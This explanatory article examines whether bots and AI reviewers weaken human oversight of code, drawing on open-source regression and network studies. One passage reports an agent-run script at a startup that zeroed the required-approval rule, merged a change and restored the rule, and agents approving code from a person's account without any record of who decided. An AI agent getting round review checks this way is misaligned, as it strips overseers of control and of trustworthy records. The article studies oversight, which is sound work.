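# Do automated code reviewers reduce human oversight of AI-written code? Evidence from open-source projects and AI labs

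## How code review works and what would count as losing human oversight

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. In the 1970s, companies did this line by line in long meetings. Most teams now do it in writing, on a web page, whenever the reviewer has time. Until recently, the reviewer was nearly always a person, sometimes helped by simple automated checks. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its AI tool Copilot now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. AI systems also write many of the changes under review.

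An automated reviewer might add a second check to the human one, or it might lead people to review code less carefully because it has already been checked. These effects are hard to tell apart because project records show who clicked what but contain very little about what people read.

### From pull request to merge

Suppose a contributor fixes how a calendar program handles leap years. The contributor opens a pull request, a page that shows the lines removed and added and lets other people comment. Automated tests run, and then people review the change. On GitHub, anyone who can read the project can be a reviewer. Each reviewer marks their review as "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes", according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Finally, a maintainer, a person with the right to merge changes into the project, merges the pull request or closes it.

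Any maintainer can decline to merge a pull request. Whether someone can stop another maintainer from merging it depends on the project's settings, which GitHub's *About protected branches* describes. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals from people with write access, an approval from a "code owner" (a person responsible for particular files), and passing results on certain tests. If an administrator requests changes, the pull request can't be merged until that administrator approves it, although anyone with write access can dismiss the request if the administrator is unavailable.

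All of this is optional. Since 2021, GitHub has let projects require pull requests without requiring any review (*Require pull requests without requiring reviews*, 2021). By default, the rules do not apply to administrators, who can also switch them off. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where AI agents did much of the programming through staff accounts. On 29 September 2026, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later.

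GitHub also records a conditional approval as an ordinary one. An engineer at the same company approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. Both were merged without the fix.

An AI reviewer normally cannot block a change. Copilot files its reviews as "Comment", which GitHub does not count toward the required approvals. But as of September 2026, administrators can let Copilot approve pull requests, and those approvals do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If a project requires one approval and turns the option on, Copilot's approval can replace the second person's. GitHub is stricter about changes that Copilot writes. Under GitHub's *Review Copilot output*, the person who requested the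 change cannot give the required approval, so another reviewer must.

### What review is for

Most programmers mention finding defects when asked why they review code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason. They also classified 570 comments from actual reviews. Only 14% were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% asked for tidier or more readable code. One senior developer complained of reviewers who commented on formatting and missed security problems in the same change.

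Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that finding faults takes more understanding of the code than the other things reviewers do. In their survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was mainly deeper and more detailed. So how useful reviewers are depends on what they already know about the code, and they learn some of that from earlier reviews. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning, unprompted, as a reason to review. Managers also wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, in case the expert left.

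In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) reduce code review to one question, which is whether the reviewer could maintain the change if its author were no longer around. They worry that code reviewed and reshaped by language models will gradually become code that only other language models can follow. Their survey of 92 developers at four companies asked about expectations, so it cannot confirm this forecast. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a team would probably notice that it no longer understood the code only after the person who did had left.

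Review also makes named people answerable for a change. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 engineers and then ran four focus groups, which spent an hour reviewing code with one another and an hour with a large language model. When colleagues reviewed each other's code, responsibility for it spread from the author to the group. This broke down with the model because "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes engineers who still cared about their work when facing a language model, but answered to their own professional standards instead of their peers. They no longer had a colleague who might later ask them to explain themselves.

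These are small qualitative studies, but a larger survey points in a similar direction. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they judge changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, they gave more weight to a clear statement of who owns the code and were more likely to withhold approval when in doubt. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were nearly the same for both. All of this evidence is self-reported rather than observed.

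### Bots, language models and agents

The simplest automated reviewer is a rule-based bot, an account that posts the result of a fixed check. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) gives Codecov as an example. After the tests run, Codecov posts a comment showing what percentage of the code they exercise, how much the change altered that percentage, and which files the change affects.

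An LLM reviewer uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to comment on a code change in one pass. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classifies LlamaPReview as an LLM reviewer. An agent reviewer also looks up the surrounding project or runs tools before it comments. Copilot's reviewer has worked this way since March 2026, fetching related code and the project's directory structure as needed (GitHub, *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026). Where the difference does not matter, "AI reviewer" means either kind.

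For human oversight, the difference between the bots and the AI reviewers matters more. A maintainer knows exactly what Codecov measures. It shows which lines the tests run, not whether those lines are correct, so the maintainer knows what is left to check. An AI reviewer may comment on anything from a misspelt name to a security hole, so when it makes no comment, the maintainer can't tell which faults it would have caught. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that people can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, but that a language model's competence as an author is uneven and partly random. The same is presumably true of a model as a reviewer, which makes it hard to know what a maintainer can safely stop checking.

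### Adding a check or replacing one

A simple model helps to pin down "adds" and "replaces". It is illustrative, and the numbers in it are made up.

Suppose a human reviewer catches a share *h* of the faults in incoming changes when working alone, and a share *h'* when working alongside an automated reviewer, counting faults that the tool also flags. If *h'* equals *h*, the tool only adds a check. If *h'* is lower than *h*, the tool has replaced some human checking, and the size of the drop shows how much.

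Assume for now that misses are independent, so that a fault the tool misses is no likelier than any other to get past the human. A fault then escapes both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h'*), and the pair catches

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h'*).

Let *h* be 0.6 and *a* be 0.3. If the human keeps working as before, the pair catches 0.72 of the faults. If the human eases off to 0.5 the pair still catches 0.65, which beats the human alone, so some replacement is affordable. The pair does worse than the human alone once (1 − *a*)(1 − *h'*) exceeds 1 − *h*, which happens when

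*h'* < (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Here that threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the human falls to 0.4, the pair reaches only 0.58, and the project would be better off without the tool.

Independence is a generous assumption, because a tool and a person may well both do best on the easy faults. In the extreme case where the tool catches only faults the human would have caught anyway, the pair catches only *h'*, and any easing off by the human means fewer faults are caught.

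The total number of faults caught can also rise while review gets worse at catching faults that take knowledge of what the project is meant to do. In a hypothetical set of 100 faults, 20 are of this kind, and the tool catches none of them. The other 80, such as misused functions, suit the tool, and it catches half. The human reviewer catches 60% of each kind without the tool and 40% with it, regardless of which faults the tool catches. Adding the tool then raises the total caught from 60 to 64 but lowers the number caught among the 20 from 12 to 8.

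| | Faults the tool can catch (80) | Faults it cannot catch (20) | All faults (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone, rate 0.6 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Human at 0.4 beside the tool | 56 | 8 | 64 |

Total catches rise by four, so a manager who looked only at the total would see an improvement. But among the 20 faults that only the human can find, catches fall by a third. The threshold doesn't reveal this loss. Because the tool's overall rate in this example is 0.4, the human's catch rate could fall to one in three before the total dropped back to 60, while any fall in that rate means fewer catches among those 20. Whether the trade is good depends on how much harm each kind of fault does.

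The model counts only faults. A team could do well by that measure and still end up with code that none of its members understands or will take responsibility for.

### What the records can show

Nobody knows *h* or *h'* for any project, because nobody has a full list of the faults and a reviewer's catches are recorded only if the reviewer writes them down. Researchers have to rely instead on observing how much people comment, what they focus on, and who interacts with whom. It is easy to mistake a change in one of these for a change in another.

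In a silent approval, a maintainer merges a pull request without leaving a comment. The pull request page looks the same whether the maintainer read only the title or read every line, ran the program and found nothing to object to.

The number of comments people write is an unreliable measure of oversight. Maintainers told Wessel and colleagues that people commented less once a bot was in place. One recalled a colleague who no longer had to point out missing tests, which saved work without reducing oversight. Another interviewee thought people might be commenting less because they trusted the bots too much. The count would fall in either case. A high count doesn't prove that people reviewed the code carefully, either. When Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted GitHub comments in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they put "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same human review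 category as detailed criticism because they could not consistently separate the two. Comments posted by a person may also be written by AI. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight pull requests in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that the engineer then checks what they found.

Attention is a closer measure of oversight, because it would distinguish a maintainer who read the code from one who read only the title. But projects don't record it, and the time between opening and merging a change is a poor substitute because it includes waiting and rewriting. Even a perfect record of which lines a reviewer looked at would need interpreting. The same engineer admitted to not reading every line, yet ran the tests behind one agent-built change and found one that failed three times out of five after the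 project's automatic checks had passed. Both engineers at the company thought their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code itself. Reviewers who read fewer lines might therefore be neglecting the code or using their effort better. Reviewers may also pay as much attention as before but in different places. Dorner and colleagues warn that they concentrate on the passages a tool has annotated and may overlook problems elsewhere.

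The pattern of contact between developers also matters, mostly for shared knowledge and answerability. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) treats review as a network through which information about changes spreads. If two developers stop discussing each other's code, information no longer spreads directly between them through review, however many comments the project still produces. A link in the network is weaker evidence that information is spreading. The silent approval in our example counts as a link between author and maintainer even though they may have exchanged nothing, and a link between two accounts may not involve two people.

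Bashi AI's records show that the company merged 263 pull requests into its main code between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding those from an automated updating bot. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an AI agent from the account of Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of those 71, the change carried marks showing that an agent had also helped to build it, though GitHub showed one colleague approving another's code. Manji made some of the approval decisions personally and had an agent submit them, and left others to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which, so there is now no way to tell them apart.

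## Test-coverage bots in 1,194 open-source projects

In *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2020) studied 1,194 GitHub projects for a year before and a year after each adopted a review bot. They reported that after adopting the bots, projects merged more pull requests and closed fewer without merging them, and developers communicated less. An extended version of the study added interviews with 12 practitioners.

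The drop in communication is the worrying result for human oversight, because people who have stopped discussing changes may also have stopped examining them. It is also the least certain result, because the regression behind it shows comments on merged pull requests rising when a project adopts the bot and taking about a year to come back down.

### What the bots measure

Of the 1,194 projects, 730 used Coveralls, 460 used Codecov, three used Elastic Machine and one used Ansible's issue bot. All four bots only report test coverage and don't judge the code, though Wessel and colleagues call them "code review bots".

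Code can have full test coverage and still be wrong. Suppose the leap-year function in the previous section's calendar program is a single line that accepts any year divisible by four. A test that tries 2024 runs that line and passes, so Codecov would show 100% coverage for the function. But the function also accepts 1900, which was not a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. Someone who knows the calendar rules would have to spot the fault.

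In the earlier model, a coverage bot's own catch rate *a* is close to zero, although the tests it prompts people to write may catch some faults. If the human reviewer checks the code less carefully, fewer faults are therefore caught. Maintainers lose nothing by no longer asking for tests that Codecov already prompts contributors to write, but a good coverage figure is no reason to read the logic less carefully, because coverage doesn't measure whether the logic is correct.

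### Which projects and which comments

Wessel and colleagues searched GHTorrent, an archive of public GitHub activity, for projects where one of the four bots had commented on a pull request. They found 4,767 that had been active for at least a year before and after the bot's first comment, which they treated as the adoption date. They removed 223 projects where the bot never commented outside the 30 days around that date, often because someone had tried it and switched it off.

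Wessel and colleagues kept only projects with at least six months of consistent pull request activity, which left 1,740. They then excluded 78 projects that used more than one of the four bots and 196 that used bots for other purposes, leaving 1,466. Finally, they removed 272 projects where the bot had posted nothing in the last four months, which left 1,194.

The last filter makes sense for a study of bots in use, but it selects projects by what happened after adoption. Projects whose maintainers disliked Coveralls and turned it off within the year are mostly missing. If they turned it off because it got in the way of discussion, the sample understates that problem.

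For each project and month, Wessel and colleagues took the median number of comments on pull requests closed that month, treating merged and unmerged ones separately. They excluded comments by bots because the bot's own posts would have raised the count. They also excluded the 30 days around adoption, when people are still getting used to the bot.

The median suits skewed data, but it can hide the change being studied. Suppose a project merges nine pull requests in a month, and because of the bot, reviewers no longer need to ask for tests on the three with the most comments. If those three still have the most comments afterwards, the median stays the same. The median also wouldn't show a collapse in discussion of the few difficult changes where review matters most.

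Before the main study, the researchers looked at two projects that had adopted Codecov in 2016: the Julia programming language and CakePHP, a toolkit for building websites. Comments rose on both merged and unmerged pull requests in CakePHP but did not change significantly in Julia. The researchers therefore expected comments to increase across the larger sample.

### The regression

The main analysis used a method called regression discontinuity. It fits one straight line to the months before adoption and another to the months after, then looks for a jump where they meet and a change in slope. The equation is

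*y* = α + β · time + γ · intervention + δ · time after intervention + η · controls + ε.

- *y* is the outcome for a project in a given month, here the logarithm of the median number of comments.
- α is the starting level.
- β is the monthly trend before adoption, with "time" counting months from the start of the two years.
- γ is the jump at adoption. "Intervention" is 0 before the bot arrives and 1 afterwards.
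- δ is the change in the monthly trend. "Time after intervention" is 0 before adoption and then counts the months since, so the slope after adoption is β + δ.
- η stands for the effects of the controls, which include the project's age, its number of contributors and the number of pull requests opened that month. The comment equation also controls for how long pull requests stayed open and how many commits (saved sets of edits) they contained.
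- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The model also gives each project and each programming language its own baseline, so that a project that always had many comments isn't mistaken for one where a bot increased them. Wessel and colleagues fitted the model eight times, once for each of four outcomes on merged pull requests and again on unmerged ones. The outcomes were comments, the number of pull requests, the time to close them and the number of commits in each.

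With the controls held fixed, the bot's estimated effect *m* months after adoption is γ + δ*m*, the difference between the fitted line and the pre-adoption trend extended to that month.

### Up 2%, then slowly back

For comments on merged pull requests, γ is +0.023 and δ is −0.002. The outcome is a logarithm, so the jump of 0.023 means roughly 2.3% more comments. If the typical merged pull request had two comments before, it would now have about 2.05.

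The estimated effect then shrinks by 0.002 a month and reaches zero when

0.023 / 0.002 = 11.5 months.

Twelve months after adoption, when the observation period ends, the estimate is 0.023 − 0.024 = −0.001, or 0.1% fewer comments than the pre-adoption trend predicts. Averaged over those twelve months, the estimate is about +0.010, or 1% more comments.

The 11.5-month estimate is imprecise because the slope is rounded. A slope reported as −0.002 could be anything from −0.0015 to −0.0025, so after the initial jump of 0.023, comments could take anywhere from 9 to 15 months to return to the old trend. At the end of the year, they might be anywhere from 0.5% above that trend to 0.7% below it. Across that range of slopes, the average over the year is still above the old trend.

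"Communication decreases" describes the slope, but not how much people wrote during the year, which barely changed and was, if anything, slightly higher. If the decline continued at the same rate for another two years, comments would end up about 5% below the old trend, but the study has no data for those years.

In an earlier draft, Wessel and colleagues analysed all 1,466 projects, including the 272 whose bots had stopped commenting. The jump was +0.018 and the change in slope −0.003, so the effect reached zero after about six months and −1.8% after twelve. Averaged over the year, it was almost exactly zero. The decline is steeper when those 272 projects are included, which would be odd if the bot caused it. Perhaps some of them were becoming less active anyway. For unmerged pull requests, the draft does show an immediate fall of about 2.5%, with no significant change in trend afterwards.

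The draft also reports how much of the variation in comments each variable explains, measured in sums of squares. For merged pull requests, the variables together explain about 5,530. The time pull requests stayed open explains 3,942 of that, and the two bot terms together explain 1.8, or about 0.03%. Knowing whether a project has a coverage bot is therefore almost no help in predicting how much its members comment. This doesn't prove that the effect is small, because projects differ so much that even a 10% rise in all of them would explain little of the variation.

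The study used up to 24 months of data from each of 1,194 projects, so it could include more than 28,000 project-months. In a sample that large, very small differences can be statistically significant.

### The headline in other people's hands

Wilson (2021), reviewing the paper, warned that the claim about communication "should be unpacked before it's shared". The researchers could see comments on pull requests but not emails or chat messages, so a conversation that moved to a chat room would look as if it had stopped.

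Wilson also suggested that comments fell because pull requests merged sooner and had less time to collect them, but that doesn't fit the analysis very well. The comment equation already controls for how long pull requests stay open, so its bot terms describe only the change in comments that remains after that adjustment. The draft also found that merging took longer once a bot was in place. The published summary omits that finding and reports only that unmerged pull requests closed faster.

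*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026), a study of projects adopting their first bot, has since stated the claim more strongly. It calls the extended version "the most rigorous causal study to date" and cites it as showing that bots reduce human communication while shortening merge times. But the coefficients in the extended version show that communication rose by 2%, and that the increase wore off within about a year.

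### More merges, fewer rejections

The number of merged pull requests jumped by about 10% (+0.095 on the log scale), and the number closed without merging dropped by about 15% (−0.163). On the log scale, these changes are roughly four and seven times as large as the jump in comments. Both estimates control for the number of pull requests opened, so an influx of contributions does not explain them.

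A project that closes 20 pull requests in a month might merge 14 and reject six. With the two jumps applied, it would merge about 15.4 and reject about 5.1, raising the share merged from 70% to 75%. Projects merged more pull requests, and people wrote about as much per merged pull request as before.

There are two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for oversight. One is that contributors now fix problems before a maintainer reviews the code. In the draft, the number of commits per merged pull request jumped by about 13% at adoption, which is consistent with contributors adding tests in response to the bot. Changes that maintainers used to reject for lacking tests would then be better tested when they arrived, and maintainers could keep the same standards.

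The other explanation is that maintainers became less strict. A favourable coverage figure may reassure them enough to merge a change they would otherwise have questioned. Wessel and colleagues didn't measure how the merged code fared later, such as how often someone had to undo or repair it, so we can't tell which happened. Both explanations could be true within a single project.

### What developers noticed

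The 12 people interviewed for the extended version gave reasons that fit either explanation. The previous section mentioned two of their points, the end of routine requests for tests and one developer's worry about overdependence. They also said that bot comments made the state of a contribution easier to see and gave maintainers more confidence in merging it. Contributors could respond to the bot without waiting for a maintainer, and discussion moved on to other matters. Some found the bots noisy. The interviews don't show whether people were more confident only about what the bot had measured.

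*What to Expect from Code Review Bots on GitHub?* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger survey of what maintainers had hoped for when their projects adopted review bots. Of the 1,960 maintainers contacted, 127 replied. The most common reason for adopting a bot was to give developers better feedback (31 people), followed by saving maintainers' effort (30). Only 22 mentioned enforcing high test coverage. Several wanted to spend less time on details such as syntax and style and more on the important parts of a review. Five hoped for better relations between people, partly because contributors don't take an automatic comment personally.

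When asked what had changed, 33 respondents reported less manual work and 23 reported no change. One said that some bots worked so well that "we can merge pull requests immediately after opening it." This illustrates the worry about bots replacing human review, but it is one person's account and gives no detail on what those bots checked.

The survey responses about comments don't fit neatly with the main finding. About 36% of respondents thought the number of comments had risen, though some may have been counting the bot's own posts. One said that a sharp drop in coverage prompts discussion, and another said that contributors and maintainers had started to discuss how best to test something. In both accounts the bot gave people something to discuss, which is consistent with the small initial rise in the regression. The response rate was about 6.5%, so the survey can suggest what may happen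 but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

A few maintainers described harm from the bots. One had seen newcomers close their pull requests after a bot commented, and another thought it daunting for newcomers to be told about lower coverage before anyone had thanked them. A contributor who gives up at that point may never hear from a human reviewer.

In separate interviews with 21 practitioners for *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues heard the same complaint about noise and found it to be the central problem with bots on pull requests. Noise could weaken oversight even where nobody trusts the bot too much, because a maintainer used to skipping automated comments may miss a useful one or a human comment among them.

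### Maintainers choose the date

A regression discontinuity is most convincing when people can't control which side of the cutoff they fall on. If students who score 80 on an exam get a scholarship and those who score 79 do not, the two groups are otherwise much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the scholarship. In this study, the cutoff is the date a project adopted the bot, which its maintainers chose. Every project in the sample adopted one, so there is no comparison group of projects without a bot.

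The design compares each project largely with itself, so lasting differences in size or culture matter less. If projects adopt bots at many different times, a single change to GitHub also can't easily produce a jump at each project's adoption date.

But maintainers presumably install a coverage bot for a reason, and that reason may also affect comments. A coverage bot needs automated tests to report on, so a project may add the bot as part of a wider effort to improve testing, along with new testing tools, stricter rules for contributors or a new maintainer who cares about testing. The regression's estimate of the bot's effect would then include the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time.

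Maintainers may also turn to a bot when things are at their worst, in which case matters may improve even if the bot does nothing. Shi and Gong describe this problem in their own before-and-after study of 2,991 projects, where contributors increasingly overwrote one another's code in the months before the first bot arrived, and did so less afterwards. For the coverage bots there is some evidence against this explanation, since the draft shows no significant trend in comments before adoption. But a straight line fitted to a whole year could miss a burst of arguments in the last month or two before adoption.

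Controlling for time to close makes sense if it affects comments and the bot does not affect it. If the bot does affect it, the control absorbs part of the bot's effect on comments. In the draft, the logarithm of time to merge jumped by 0.318 at adoption, and each one-unit increase in it was associated with an increase of 0.093 in the logarithm of comments. The product is about +0.03, more than the draft's entire jump in comments of +0.018.

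That sum is only a rough guide. Longer discussions also keep pull requests open, and the equation for merge time controls for comments, so each equation adjusts for the other's outcome. The sum also can't be applied to the smaller published sample. Still, the effect of interest is about 2%, so the choice of controls could easily change its size or even its sign.

Shi and Gong list several better designs. Researchers could compare projects that adopted a bot in a given year with projects that had not yet adopted one but later did, or match adopters with similar projects that never adopted one. A simpler test is to pretend that each project adopted its bot six months earlier and rerun the regression. If it also showed a jump of about 0.02 at the invented date, the jump at the real date would be weak evidence that the bot had an effect.

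### Other bots and GitHub Actions

Similar studies of other automation don't settle the direction of the effect. *The power of bots* (Wessel et al., 2018) examined 351 popular GitHub projects, 93 of which used bots of various kinds, and found no consistent, statistically significant change in comments, commits, changed files or time to close. This suggests that adopting a bot rarely produces a large, uniform drop in discussion. The finding is compatible with the later result, because a sample of that size would probably miss a 2% change.

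GitHub Actions provides a closer comparison. This GitHub feature runs tasks automatically when something happens in a project, such as running the tests when someone opens a pull request. In *GitHub Actions*, Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues applied the same regression to 662 projects that had used the feature for at least a year. Comments on merged pull requests fell when projects adopted the feature and then grew, the reverse of the pattern for coverage bots.

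| Comments on | Jump at adoption | Change in slope per month | Effect reaches zero after | Estimated effect at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests, coverage bots (1,194 projects) | +0.023 | −0.002 | 11.5 months | −0.1% |
| Merged pull requests, coverage bots (draft, 1,466 projects) | +0.018 | −0.003 | 6 months | −1.8% |
| Merged pull requests, GitHub Actions (662 projects) | −0.023 | +0.006 | 3.8 months | +5% |
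| Unmerged pull requests, GitHub Actions (662 projects) | +0.034 | −0.018 | 1.9 months | −17% |

The last two columns are calculated from the printed coefficients, which are rounded. The two kinds of automation may have different effects, since GitHub Actions can publish a program or greet a newcomer as well as run tests. The comments may also have been counted differently. The coverage study's definition of the measure mentions removing bot comments, while Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues write about human conversation but don't mention removing bot comments in their definition. Jumps of around 0.02 in either direction could also come from other changes in the projects at the time. The fall on unmerged pull requests is much larger and harder to dismiss, although it too is measured from a date the projects chose themselves.

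The GitHub Actions paper also reports more rejected pull requests after adoption, but again its coefficients don't quite support that summary. Before adoption, the logarithm of unmerged pull requests was rising by 0.012 a month. It dropped by 0.041 at adoption and then rose by only 0.005 a month. Rejections kept growing, but more slowly than before, so these figures give no reason to attribute the growth to GitHub Actions. In a separate analysis of Actions that check code quality, the group most like the coverage bots, the researchers reported fewer rejections.

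A smaller study, *Between JIRA and GitHub* (Moharil, Orlov and colleagues, 2022), looked at what the comments were about. It examined ASFBot, a bookkeeping bot used by Apache Software Foundation projects, which discuss bugs and tasks on a separate site, JIRA. When someone opens or merges a related pull request on GitHub, ASFBot posts a note on the JIRA page, which a developer previously had to remember to do. Of the 64 projects where the bot was active, the researchers kept nine that had no other bots on JIRA and enough activity before and after adoption.

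The total number of human comments did not change significantly, though nine projects are too few to rule out a modest change. Comments that mentioned pull requests or fixes, the kind ASFBot makes unnecessary, fell by 0.153 at adoption on the model's scale. The bot may have taken over this chore without affecting other discussion, but that doesn't explain why these comments then grew by about 0.02 a month relative to the earlier trend, enough to make up the loss in a little over seven months.

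Sorting comments by subject would also help in studying the coverage bots, because the monthly median does not distinguish a request for missing tests from a question about whether the code does the right thing. The median also doesn't show who is talking to whom, so a 2023 proposal suggested studying bots through the network of developers instead.

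## Who works with whom: studies of developer networks

Suppose four developers write 12 comments on one another's pull requests in a month, two for each of the six possible pairs. After the project adopts a bot, they still write 12, but all 12 are between the same two people. The total is the same, although five of the six pairs no longer comment on each other's pull requests. Conversely, if every pair goes from two comments to one, the total halves but all six pairs still comment.

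Wessel and colleagues found a small change in comments after projects adopted coverage bots, but who talks to whom could have changed in almost any way. If only two people discuss the code, the project depends on them to know why it is the way it is.

### A plan for comparing networks

Röseler, Scholtes and Gote (2023), in *A Network Perspective on the Influence of Code Review Bots*, proposed to study the ties between developers. Their paper is a registered report, a research plan that a conference accepts before the researchers carry out the main study. It sets out hypotheses and methods but contains no findings about the effects of bots.

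The plan starts from a co-editing network, which links two developers when one edits lines the other wrote. Software called git2net builds this network from a project's history of saved changes. If Ben rewrites a line of Ana's in the calendar program's leap-year function, the network gains a dated tie from Ben to Ana, and further edits increase the tie's weight. A second network links developers to the files they have edited. If a file is tied to only one developer, probably nobody else has worked on it, a situation that managers in Bacchelli and Bird's study wanted to avoid.

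Röseler and colleagues have two hypotheses for each network:

- H1: Co-editing networks differ between projects that use review bots and projects that don't.
- H2: Co-editing networks change after a project adopts a review bot.
- H3: Networks of developers and files differ between projects with and without bots.
- H4: Networks of developers and files change after adoption.

None of the four hypotheses predicts a direction, so either a denser or a sparser network would support H2. The researchers also plan to test six measures of each co-editing network. If the bots had no effect and the measures were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would give about a 26% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers plan to use a significance threshold suited to the sample size but don't mention correcting for the number of measures.

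To test H1 and H3, Röseler and colleagues would match projects that use bots with similar projects that don't, based on programming language, size and age. They acknowledge that a difference between the two groups would not prove that bots caused it, because projects whose members already collaborate little may be more likely to adopt bots.

The tests of H2 and H4 compare each project's six months before adoption with its six months after, leaving out a month around the adoption date. The researchers would then repeat the comparison at random dates in the same project's history. If a project's network usually thins out by 5% from one half-year to the next as the project ages, a 5% drop at adoption is little evidence that adoption had an effect. Like the invented-date test in the previous section, this check can't separate the bot's effect from that of whatever led the maintainers to adopt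 it.

The sample would include much smaller projects than most earlier studies did, since a project needs only three contributors, 30 commits and ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). In a preliminary search of 319,903 projects, the researchers found 14,197 uses of five review tools. The coverage bots Codecov and Coveralls made up 96% of these uses, and only 28 uses were of Codeball, a tool that scores pull requests with AI. The completed study would therefore be mostly about coverage bots and would provide little evidence about AI reviewers.

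### Editing someone's code is not talking to them

The network would show a tie between Ben and Ana even if Ben rewrote her line years after she left the project. But if a maintainer spends an hour explaining to Ben why his leap-year fix fails for 1900, and Ben corrects it himself, the conversation creates no tie because the maintainer hasn't edited anything. The maintainer would have created a tie by correcting Ben's line, even without discussing it with him.

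A bot that prompts contributors to fix their own changes could therefore remove co-editing ties without ending any conversations. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot capture other interactions, such as exchanges on outside channels. The networks also leave out comments on the pull request page, which is a serious gap for a study of code review.

Fewer ties between developers might be an improvement. Shi and Gong found that contributors overwrote one another's code less after their project adopted its first bot. They may have been clashing less, or each may have moved to a separate part of the program. The network of developers and files could help distinguish these explanations, since in the second case each file would have fewer editors than before.

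### Counting the bot as a member

Researchers also have to decide whether to include a bot in the network. If five developers form a ring in which each works with two others, they have 5 of the 10 possible ties, a density of 0.50. If a bot arrives and two of those ties disappear, leaving three people connected in a row and a separate pair, the density among the people falls to 3 out of 10, or 0.30.

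If the bot comments on everyone's pull requests and the researchers count it as a sixth member, it adds five ties. The network then has 8 of 15 possible ties, a density of 0.53. It looks slightly denser than before, although two of the five ties between humans have gone.

Other measures that Röseler and colleagues plan to use can go wrong in the same way. Algebraic connectivity is zero when a network has split into separate parts and higher when the network is harder to split. The clustering coefficient measures how often two contacts of the same member are also tied to each other.

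| Measure | Five people before | Five people after | After, with the bot counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Average ties per member | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 1.38 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The network of people has split in two. Including the bot puts everyone within two steps of everyone else, and it sharply raises the clustering coefficient because any two people who are still linked now have the bot as a shared contact.

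Codecov would not cause this problem in a co-editing network, because it posts comments and doesn't edit code. Bots that commit changes could, and the registered report doesn't explain how the researchers would treat them. Removing bot accounts wouldn't help at a company like Bashi AI, where agents worked through staff accounts, so the agents' edits would count as ties between colleagues.

### Bots at the centre of ten projects

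In a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *An Exploratory Study of Bot Activity and Its Effects on Open-Source Software*, Lance-Perlick (2025) put bots and people into the same networks for ten open-source projects. The ties came from activity on pull requests and issues (pages for reporting bugs or discussing tasks), so they reflect conversation more closely than ties based on co-editing do. Each network covered six months and overlapped the next by three months.

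Even finding the bots was difficult. Detection tools and existing lists flagged 128 accounts, but 35 of them appeared to belong to people, some of whom wrote their commits from a template. Of the other 93 accounts, 50 had been active only briefly or had done very little.

The thesis measures centrality, or how important an account's position in the network is, in two ways. Eigenvector centrality is high for accounts with ties to well-connected accounts. Hierarchy centrality is high for accounts whose many contacts have few ties to one another, as might be the case for a coordinator.

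The thesis counts roughly the top fifth of contributors as core developers, and bots nearly always scored above that cut-off. In six of the ten projects, bots consistently ranked in the top three. In Keras (a machine-learning library), Gogs (a code-hosting program) and Ghost (a publishing platform), some bots at times ranked above every human. Codecov made the top ten for eigenvector centrality in four of Ghost's networks, and its median rank in those four was first.

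An account could get a high hierarchy score without doing anything. In React, a toolkit for building web pages, a bot posted a link to the CodeSandbox website in a discussion among several central contributors. GitHub recorded the link as a mention of an account called CodeSandbox, which had never taken part in the project. That one mention gave the account a score of 6, while a bot that had commented 19 times scored 5. In Gogs, an automated account sometimes caused more than half of all recorded events but did not rank especially high, because it mostly locked discussions.

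Codecov's position in Ghost therefore shows only that it posted where the central people were active, not that anyone relied on its assessments or that people had stopped talking to one another. Lance-Perlick also warns that bots can distort the ranking of humans. A maintainer who makes important design decisions may rank below someone who often replies to automated updates.

To study bot adoption, the thesis compares project totals, such as merges, comments and closing times, over the year before and the year after. The thesis does not compare ties between people before and after adoption. The number of active developers usually explained more of the variation than the bot did. The effect of a bot was statistically significant in about 15% to 20% of cases.

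That is weak evidence that the bots had any effect. The thesis reports results with *p*-values up to 0.1, and most of its models have one or two terms for the bot. If the count uses the same cut-off, roughly 10% of cases with one term and 19% of cases with two would have at least one significant term by chance.

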